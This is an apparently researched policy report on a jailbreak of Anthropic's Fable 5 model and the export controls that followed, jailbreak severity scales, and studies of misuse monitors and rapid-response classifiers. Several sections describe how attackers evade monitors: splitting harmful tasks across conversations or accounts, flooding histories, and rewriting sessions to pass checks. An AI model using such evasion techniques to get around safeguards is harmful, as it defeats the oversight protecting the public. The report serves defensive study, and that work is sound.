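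### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic answered that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Export controls on Fable 5 therefore could not have kept this particular ability from a foreign army. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic added that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

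This answers Amazon's demonstration well, but it answers the fear behind the order less well, because finding a few easy flaws doesn't show how much further the same method could go. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. However, this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and the company had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale.

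Fable 5 also wrote exploit code in one case, which doesn't fit Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop puts exploit development in the "high-risk dual use" category, which the company intends to block, and Anthropic specifically said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the safeguards failed to block something they were meant to block, even if the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

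### Criticism from outside

Few outside commentators defended how the government acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. A private order also leaves other developers unsure how to avoid the same treatment. Because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

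*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives this suspicion some support. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This suggests that a rule based on jailbreaks alone would have affected other companies before Anthropic. It doesn't prove unfair treatment, because the test took place after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5, and weak safeguards matter less on a less capable model.

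Reddie's more basic complaint was that export controls are designed for things that cross a border, whereas Fable 5 stayed on American servers and foreign users only got access to what it could do. Regulating access means that providers have to monitor users, judge their intentions and step in when something looks suspicious. A government that regulates access therefore gives companies a reason to record more about their customers, starting with nationality, even if it never mentions data retention.

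Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also criticised the remedy, because the new classifier recognises one technique and the underlying model can still do what it did before. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* described the bypass as trivial and the response as disproportionate, but reported that OpenAI had started releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages, apparently because of what had happened to Anthropic.

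Members of both parties also questioned the bureau at the July hearing. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the path in the June order. That answer might reasonably make a developer doubt that the scheme is voluntary.

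### The part that data retention played

Anthropic itself brought up data retention in its statement of 12 June, writing that the 30-day rule "allows us to research and mitigate jailbreaks" despite the harm to its relations with customers. In effect, it told the government that a successful jailbreak need not be a disaster, because the company could find it and shut it down.

There is no sign that the government asked for data retention. The published passages of Lutnick's letters don't mention it, and neither does Kessler's reported testimony. The visible change between the order and its lifting was the new classifier. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models without any text being stored, which would have been difficult if the settlement had required storage.

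Stored conversations also had little to do with uncovering the bypass, since Amazon's researchers found and reported it. But Anthropic could have searched them for similar requests to see whether anyone else had used the method, a question that should have interested the government. The rule had been in force for only three days, so Anthropic should still have had nearly all the traffic. Finding no other uses would have been some of the best evidence it could offer. Neither its statement of 12 June nor its longer account of 30 June mentions such a search.

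Anthropic's later promises to the government make stored data more important, because the company can only report misuse that it detects. It promised to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, to show them its threat reports before publication, and to take part in the new vulnerability clearinghouse. The promises refer to techniques and patterns rather than to customers' conversations, but a customer who worries about government access might want that distinction in a contract.

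### A scale for severity

Much of the June dispute was about how bad the jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published the draft of its severity scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** over existing tools gets the top score for output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts.
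- **Breadth** is zero for a technique that works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** counts only the work and skill an attacker needs after learning the technique.
- **Discoverability** gets the full score for a public technique and zero for one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential.

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

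Anthropic has not published a score for the Amazon finding, but we can easily work one out from the draft. If weaker, widely available models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. The finding would have looked more serious on those axes, because the method worked on several vulnerabilities and took little skill to use. The method was confidential at first, but Anthropic's own statement then publicly described its general form.

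The result therefore depends entirely on whether the capability gain was zero, which Anthropic and the unnamed officials disagreed about. The draft also adopts Anthropic's main argument from June as the rule that decides the score. The rule is sensible, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak if they could get the same results without it. But someone still has to test how widely the technique works, preferably not the company that sells the model.

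The scale also measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. As downloadable models improve, many jailbreaks of the best models will become less severe without anyone fixing them.

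The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed a rival test a few days before the controls ended. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also uses four axes. One is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model does on its own. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this, although an attack on a company's network usually takes many steps.

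In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware noted in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it looks a lot like Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, had shaped it. The framework scores each factor from zero to three. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards, and a three for scope means the technique works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

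| | CNAS, June | Anthropic's draft, July | Frontier Model Forum, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of uses | Universality | Breadth | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Ease of obtaining it | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Length of task | Depth | No separate axis | No separate axis |
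| Result | Stronger response for higher risk | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum advises against relying on its framework yet. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December and will test the framework on different jailbreaks. The Forum also stresses that a score of zero means ordinary security practices should be enough to deal with a jailbreak, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

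None of the three proposals scores how likely the provider is to notice someone using the jailbreak. Suppose two companies have equally severe jailbreaks, but one bans most abusers within an hour and the other learns of the abuse from news reports. The public is safer with the first company, yet both would get the same rating. If governments adopt a scale like this, good monitoring will not improve a provider's rating, and Anthropic's main argument for its 30-day rule will not affect it.

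### Government testers

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, both government bodies, do most of the public testing of these safeguards. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the same Commerce Department that imposed the controls. Both bodies work with developers to test models before release.

In April 2026, the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. It had developed a stronger automated attack method in February, and CNAS thinks the method has made jailbreaks easier to find again after a period of improving defenses.

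The institute's work on Fable 5 makes the June order harder to understand. Before the launch, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that, on the published evidence, went further than Amazon's method because it sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. That jailbreak led to no export controls. Perhaps American officials had seen something worse in the Amazon report, or perhaps they reacted to how they received the news and how Anthropic responded.

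CNAS wants a permanent procedure for such cases. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models, rate their severity and recommend a response. That could range from a fix to restricting access to users with verified identities or, in the worst cases, closing public access. Trying the Amazon method on other models would have directly tested Anthropic's main objection, and might have taken only a few days with ready access to the models.

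Since June, Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with engineers and computing power to help them test. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. An AI Frontiers article considers such channels a matter of public safety because one of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A government laboratory is unlikely to find all of those by itself.

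### What EU law requires

The EU wrote its rules before it had a case like Fable 5. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that mainly covers the largest models. Under Article 55, these developers must test their models against adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models from theft. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

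Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives more detail. Those who follow its chapter on safety and security are expected to use safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks, and to continue monitoring after release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrated how this might work with a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on that chapter.

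The code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

The Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, so a jailbreak doesn't automatically count as one. The Amazon finding caused no known harm, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report it as a serious incident. A developer that follows the code could still have to revise its safety assessment if a jailbreak undermines its stated reasons for considering the model safe to release.

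The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A company that keeps no records is less likely to notice an incident, and so may have less to report. The code reduces this problem by requiring monitoring, but it leaves developers a lot of choice about how to do it. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers of general-purpose models to keep users' prompts for 30 days or any other fixed period. A company could cite its European duties as a reason for some kind of monitoring, but it would still have to justify keeping the full text of prompts under data protection law.

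## Does analysing requests together catch attacks that single checks miss?

Software that analyses related requests together usually finds more attacks than software that checks each one alone. In an August 2026 experiment, for example, it found 75% of the attacks, while checking each conversation separately found 45%. But the best detectors kept only a small part of a user's history, and most of them flagged far more harmless traffic than a provider with millions of customers could accept.

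These experiments measure detection. None tested whether monitoring lowered the attack success rate, so that attackers completed fewer harmful tasks.

### Detectors that remember past queries

The idea of analysing requests together comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. An attacker can fool a classifier by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice, but finding the right alteration usually takes a long series of nearly identical queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for that series instead of judging each picture separately. Their detector stores a user's recent queries for a limited time and raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to several earlier ones. They set it to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

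The provider would then close the account, so the researchers measured success by how many accounts an attacker would need. They stored a compact numerical encoding of each picture instead of the picture itself, partly for privacy.

They tried to evade their own detector and concluded that it held up. But *Blacklight* (2020) reported that the detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that defenses of this kind could not yet be relied on. The detectors for language models are newer, and few people have tried hard to break them, so their results may also turn out to be too optimistic.

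### Monitoring within one conversation

A monitor can look for a decomposition attack inside a single conversation without an archive. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a "lightweight sequential monitor". After each new request, a language model reads the requests so far and estimates whether together they serve a harmful goal. The researchers tested it on harmful tasks they had split into innocent-looking steps, and found that mixing in unrelated harmless steps made the attacks harder to recognise.

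*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) retested this design on 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from the same collection, typically with seven requests each. An AI model played the assistant and made up the results of its actions. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the assistant's current message caught 78% of the attacks. A simple version of the 2025 design caught 94%, and another monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96%.

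The monitors did much worse on timing. The researchers checked whether the first flag came between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. It did in only 14% of attacks with the simple version of the 2025 design, and in about half with the best monitor. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag can still stop an attack, but many of these flags were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, which suggests that the monitors would also interrupt people who were never going to do anything wrong.

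A monitor that works well on one kind of attack can be useless on another. One that judged the content of the whole conversation was very good at spotting decomposition attacks, but no better than chance at spotting prompt injection. When the researchers told it to judge the assistant's actions instead, it did well on both.

The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody adapted to the monitors. The 10% limit is also very high compared with the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's final classifiers refused. An attacker can avoid this kind of monitoring altogether by starting a new conversation for each step.

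### Monitoring across one user's conversations

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied attacks spread over separate conversations. They needed questions that an attacker would need a strong model to answer, so they generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that well-guarded models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models without such safeguards agreed on. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

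In the decomposition attack, a weak model splits a question into harmless-looking ones, sends them to a strong model and works out the answer from the replies. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, mostly because it refused to answer. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition to 50.6%.

The researchers then tried to detect the attacks and scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless case. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, scored 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on single prompts from decomposition attacks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

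Next, the researchers gave the detector a memory of each user. It kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400, because an attacker could push incriminating requests out of a memory of recent prompts by sending many harmless ones. With this selection, the AUC of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so memory helped much more when the model was better at connecting related requests.

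This attacker adapted by adding harmless requests, which still raised false positives for every detector the researchers tried. The researchers also assumed that the provider could trace all the requests to one user.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, a phishing kit for stealing passwords and an improvised incendiary device. They tried each task in a single request, in one longer conversation and split across separate conversations. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the required parts. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded in a single request, 26% in one longer conversation and 37.4% across separate conversations. Splitting the task made little difference for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

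The Magnet detector keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that each type of attack needs, and after every conversation a language model ticks off any that the assistant provided. Ticks are permanent, so harmless conversations in between don't lower the count. Magnet flags a user who has collected enough components for any one type of attack.

| Detector | Attacks found | Flags that were correct |
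|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's checklist | 75.0% | About 95% |

Having some memory of earlier conversations evidently mattered more than the type of memory. The percentages fit an even split of the 336 test cases into 168 attacks and 168 harmless users. If that was the split, Magnet found only five more attacks than the detector that kept 20 messages, but 51 more than the one with no memory. It also wrongly flagged six harmless users (3.6%), compared with three for the detector with no memory.

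The attacker in this experiment stayed on one account and did not adapt. In a separate test, the researchers flooded the history with copies of one attack conversation. With 25 copies, the share of attacks found fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that kept 20 messages, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. But a checklist can only catch attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts, so it would miss an entirely new type.

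### Reading everything can be worse

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether giving a detector more of a user's history always improves detection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the same 26 attacks, each spread over an average of about 24 sessions, in three forms. It saw either each session separately, the full log in order, or a selection of 50 high-ranking messages.

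In each of the 26 original attacks, at least one session looked bad by itself, so the single-session check found them all. The check of the full log found 23, and the check of the selection found 25. Another AI model then rewrote the suspicious sessions, with up to six tries at getting each one past the single-session check. After this, the single-session check found 14 attacks, the full-log check found 13 and the selection check found 19.

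Reading the full log was no better than having no memory, although the log fitted easily into what the model could process at once. Presumably the model missed the relevant messages among all the others. With the full log, it also raised false alarms on 7 of 28 harmless cases, compared with 3 for the selection and 12 for the single-session check.

This was a small test by one author at a company, Intrinsec AI, using one family of models and prompts that he did not optimise. A difference of five or six attacks could easily shrink in a larger test. The rewriting was also aimed only at the single-session check, and someone who tried to fool the selection might have succeeded. Even so, the result suggests that storing more text does not automatically find more attacks. The provider would also need a good way to pick out the few messages that matter.

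### Monitoring across accounts

An attacker can use several accounts to evade any detector that checks one user at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack and a monitor to catch it. A weaker model directed the attack by giving copies of GPT-5.2 small, ordinary-looking engineering jobs without revealing the overall aim. It solved 37% to 40% of a set of hard hacking exercises this way, and none by itself. A standard monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

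The new monitor works in several steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents roughly what it is about.
3. It uses the embedding to place the conversation in a group with similar ones from any account.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or the group has built up enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the group together and decides whether to refuse the request.

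The last step is slow and expensive, but the system needs it so rarely that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. With 100 times as many, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. At a stricter setting, the new monitor caught 85% of the attacks and disrupted 4.3% of the harmless conversations, while the standard monitor would have had to disrupt 9% to catch as many. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and a large provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each malicious one.

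An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. By then, the attacker may already have had answers to dozens of others, and could perhaps have continued from another account. The time to detection is therefore a better guide to the harm prevented than the share of attacks caught, though it doesn't measure how many attacks were completed.

Those figures come from a fixed attack, but the researchers also had six people try to beat successive versions of the monitor for two months. These red teamers could see the monitor's scores and groupings, and used 1,159 user IDs. They found they could disguise related requests so that the monitor put them in different groups, so the researchers made it check several nearby groups. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which people tried to mislead it.

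In the same exercise, the monitor also became more likely to flag a jailbreak as related attempts built up in other sessions, even when the attacker switched accounts, because people tend to reuse variations of the same trick. More text within the same conversation helped only up to a point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded in February 2026 that providers should monitor batches of requests as well as single ones, because automated attacks can set off many flags before they succeed.

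The grouping method requires comparing embeddings from different customers and then reading some of their conversations side by side, so a count of flags is not enough. The method would be hard to use under OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems, where each customer stores its own text.

### How much history the detectors needed

The experiments differ in whose requests they compare and what they have to keep:

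| Study | Requests compared | What the detector keeps | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | Nothing once the conversation ends | No |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | One user's | Up to 30 suspicious prompts | Yes, by adding harmless requests |
| Isak and Dressman | One user's | A checklist of components | No, except for the flooding test |
| Azarafrooz | Many sessions | 50 messages | Only to the single-session check |
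| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Many accounts' | Suspicious conversations, in groups | In the separate red-team exercise |

None of these studies compared a week of history with a month. They measure history in prompts or sessions rather than days, and 400 prompts might be a day's use for a busy programmer or a year's use for someone else. The studies support keeping some memory between conversations, but they don't show that it should last 30 days or contain everything.

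A provider could keep something as small as Magnet's checklist for much longer than full text, but the checklist would contain only what its designers had thought to look for. If experts add a new type of attack to Magnet in June, it can find the components that users collected in May only if someone still has the conversations. This is the best reason the experiments give for keeping the full text, but none of the studies measured how many extra attacks doing so would find.

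### Ten million accounts

Attackers are much rarer among real customers than in a benchmark, so false alerts can outnumber true ones, as in the example of OpenAI's alerts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It will produce 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct.

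In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of accounts that are malicious, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. When π is tiny, f matters much more than r. A detector that caught all 100 attackers would add only ten true alerts, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

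The provider can't ban all 10,090 accounts, but it can investigate them further. Suppose a stronger AI model reviews the alerts and confirms 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 attackers and about 100 innocent customers, so almost half of the remaining alerts are correct. If a person needs ten minutes for each case, checking the remaining accounts would take about 30 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for the original list.

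The second review dismisses nine of the attackers that the first stage caught, and it can't recover the ten that the first stage missed. The calculation assumes that the second model can tell false alerts from real ones, which may be hard if both models read the same few excerpts. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alerts, 2,000 innocent customers would still be flagged.

The published detectors have much higher false-alarm rates than the 0.1% in this example. At the rates that Brown and colleagues measured in 2026 with the larger amount of harmless traffic, the provider would get about 66 true alerts and 147,000 false ones. Those rates already include the system's second stage. They are per conversation, so a customer with 30 conversations a month would have about a 36% chance of at least one wrongful refusal that month, if the errors were independent.

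That comparison is probably too harsh. The harmless traffic in the experiment included a lot of work by coding agents, which looks more like hacking than a recipe request does. Researchers often choose harmless cases that are hard to tell from attacks, so a detector should wrongly flag a smaller share of 10 million ordinary accounts. But these benchmarks can't show whether the real false-alarm rate would be 1%, which would make the list of alerts useless, or 0.01%, which would keep it manageable.

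A provider can also raise the share of alerts that are correct by checking fewer accounts. Suppose 100,000 accounts have had several requests blocked by the live classifiers, and 80 of the 100 attackers are among them. If the provider ran the original detector only on these accounts, it would get 72 true alerts and about 100 false ones before any second review. But it would miss the other 20 attackers, who might be the ones using decomposition attacks.

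Second-stage reviewers usually need text, because a suspicion score doesn't show why an account was flagged. But they need only the text of the 10,090 flagged accounts, about 0.1% of the total. A provider could store only checklists or scores for each account until it is first flagged, then start saving its conversations. The provider would lose most of what an attacker wrote before the flag, so this approach would work much better against a campaign that lasts for weeks than against one that is nearly over by then.

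## Does learning from recorded attacks stop later ones?

Training a classifier on recorded jailbreaks makes similar ones fail much more often. In one 2024 experiment, training on a single example of each technique stopped nearly all later uses of it and most altered versions. But training on one technique has helped much less against others. Providers can also often get training examples without storing customers' conversations.

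### From one example to a new classifier

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argued that providers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed and concentrate on fixing them quickly. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider observes a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 variants in the same style, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The provider retrains a safety classifier on these variants, mixed with harmless requests.
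4. Researchers test the classifier on new attacks that use the same technique, and on altered versions that they kept out of the training data.

Researchers tested learning from recorded attacks with six known jailbreak techniques and three language models, including GPT-4o. After one example of each technique, the success rate fell by 99.6% for familiar versions of the attacks and by 93.6% for altered ones.

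Training on generated variants made attacks much less likely to succeed. When the researchers trained the classifier on the one recorded example, repeated many times, 12% of attempts succeeded across both tests. With 1,000 variants per technique, this fell to about 1.3%. They also tested a filter that looks for patterns in the text, which did well on familiar attacks too but lost much more of its effectiveness on altered ones than the classifier did.

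The "unfamiliar" attacks were all altered versions of techniques the classifier had already seen, so the experiment didn't test whether examples of five techniques help against a sixth. The researchers had also prepared the test attacks in advance, so no attacker could respond to the new classifier. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but this result is slightly optimistic because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

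The experiment also assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, which is difficult. Peng and colleagues suggested doing this through monitoring, bug bounties and reports from outsiders. They warned that fixing a jailbreak quickly may not be enough if a single answer can do serious harm.

### When the attacker adapts too

Defences tend to perform much worse once attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers, including people, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily solve this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that models trained this way remained brittle when the examples covered too few strategies. Across the defences tested on one small model, the best attack succeeded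 21.7% of the time on average when it was fixed and 41.8% when it could adapt.

Most of those defences stayed the same while the attacker changed. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that also changes. After each conversation, a language model judges whether the assistant did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a rule about what to look for and how to respond. When later requests arrive, the system adds the most relevant rules to the assistant's instructions, which doesn't require retraining the assistant.

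One automated attacker, which revised its prompts based on the model's replies, succeeded on 50% of harmful tasks against DeepSeek V4 Flash with no added defence. The best existing defence reduced this to 35.2%, and the new system reduced it to 7.8%. The new system's advantage was much smaller on Kimi K3, which resisted attacks better without added defences. The attacker succeeded on 13.9% of tasks with the best existing defence and 10.5% with the new system. A commercial model that already has strong classifiers might gain even less.

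The system keeps only the conversations that the judge considers harmful. A provider could copy this by reading each conversation once, saving the attacks and deleting everything else within minutes. But the judge in these experiments was the same model as the assistant, so it might miss the same attacks. A provider that had deleted a missed jailbreak couldn't recheck it later with a better judge, which Anthropic was able to do with its contractors' transcripts.

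### Six rounds of updates at Sangfor

The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies sells a safety classifier that screens traffic for other businesses' AI systems. Since April 2026 it has updated the classifier mainly through an automated process, which *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training conversations, and the company retrains the classifier.

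An automated update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. From April to June, 15 new threats got past the classifier in use, and the automated process dealt with 14 of them. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Sangfor's staff then took over.

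Ming and colleagues give scores for six of these threats before and after each update. The score runs from 0 to 100, and falls when the classifier misses attacks or flags harmless traffic. The first three rows are jailbreak techniques and the others are new kinds of harmful content:

| Threat | Original classifier | Just before training on this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
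| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |

Five rounds of training on other threats raised the classifier's score for attacks in mathematical notation by only about 11 points, while one round that included examples of that technique added another 28. This suggests that learning from old attacks doesn't make the classifier much better at recognising a new kind, so a provider has to keep finding new examples.

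The updates also reduced false positives. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but it also flagged 67% of harmless ones. After training on role-play, it caught about 98% of the harmful requests and flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. Earlier gains lasted because Sangfor trains each version from scratch on all the examples it has accumulated. The company therefore has to keep its training examples for much longer than 30 days, but most of them are synthetic.

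This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the scores don't measure how many attackers gave up or found another jailbreak that worked. The process also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation.

Detecting a new threat may be harder than training a classifier on it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that picks out prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. The classifier needed a median of only two update steps to reach its best performance against a new wave of attacks, although one wave took 38. Protection against some disguised prompts also levelled off lower. When Ming and colleagues tested the classifier on Sangfor's threats, it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, because those requests looked like ordinary traffic.

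Sangfor gets its examples of new jailbreak techniques from customers' feedback, its own red teams, research papers and security forums. For new kinds of harmful content, it relies mainly on customers to report what got through, as when a bank noticed gambling requests. Software also searches the traffic for groups of at least 30 unusual conversations. Stored text is clearly useful for this search, which can find problems that nobody has identified yet. But one careful group might use a technique in fewer than 30 conversations. Staff also check every new threat before training starts, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

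### The classifier trained after the Amazon report

In June 2026, while Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic trained a classifier on the method that Amazon's researchers had reported. According to Anthropic, the resulting system blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases but produced more false positives.

Even a 1% failure rate could be a problem if attackers can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would give them a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few replies that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It gave no separate figure for altered versions of the technique, on which Peng and colleagues' classifier did less well.

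The case shows that a provider of a leading model can learn from an attack and block it within weeks. But the provider got the example from Amazon's researchers, so the case doesn't show that it needs customer logs. The researchers also explained what they had done, and a stored conversation wouldn't include that explanation.

### Changes to Fable's safeguards since June

Anthropic said it would store conversations partly to reduce false positives, and it has since reduced them substantially. Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), but they blocked almost all questions about biology. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut these blocks by about 85% in its own tests.

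*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic improved the classifier. The company rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and produced new training data from the revised list. As the paper describes it, the improvement came from writing better rules. The paper doesn't attribute it to stored conversations, though staff may have looked at blocked requests to decide what to permit.

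Fable 5.1, released in September, had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this is partly because customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Amazon's method had mostly made Fable 5 find vulnerabilities, so within three months Anthropic was apparently allowing much of what it had trained the June classifier to block. The 60% figure therefore combines the effects of the policy change and improvements to the classifier.

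According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic assembled the training data for its cyber classifiers by starting with a set of harmful exchanges, adding versions that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then repeatedly adding attacks from its own automated red teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic doesn't identify who produced the original exchanges. Some may have come from customers, but the company doesn't attribute any improvement to them.

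Real traffic did help Anthropic measure how often Fable 5.1 blocked searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring had selected, and a language model graded it in a way meant to protect users' privacy. This is a good use of customers' requests because invented ones may not resemble what programmers ask, but it requires only a sample.

Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers its safeguards as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop in blocks isn't enough to establish its cause. Some companies using the later models also had temporary zero data retention, so Anthropic didn't have their conversations.

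### Customer logs and other sources of examples

In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed rapid response separately from offline monitoring, threat intelligence and its bug bounty. Any of the other three could supply the attacks that rapid response learns from. The main sources each have different gaps:

| Source | Main advantage | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer logs | Shows what real attackers do | Jailbreaks that nobody recognises, and text the provider doesn't hold |
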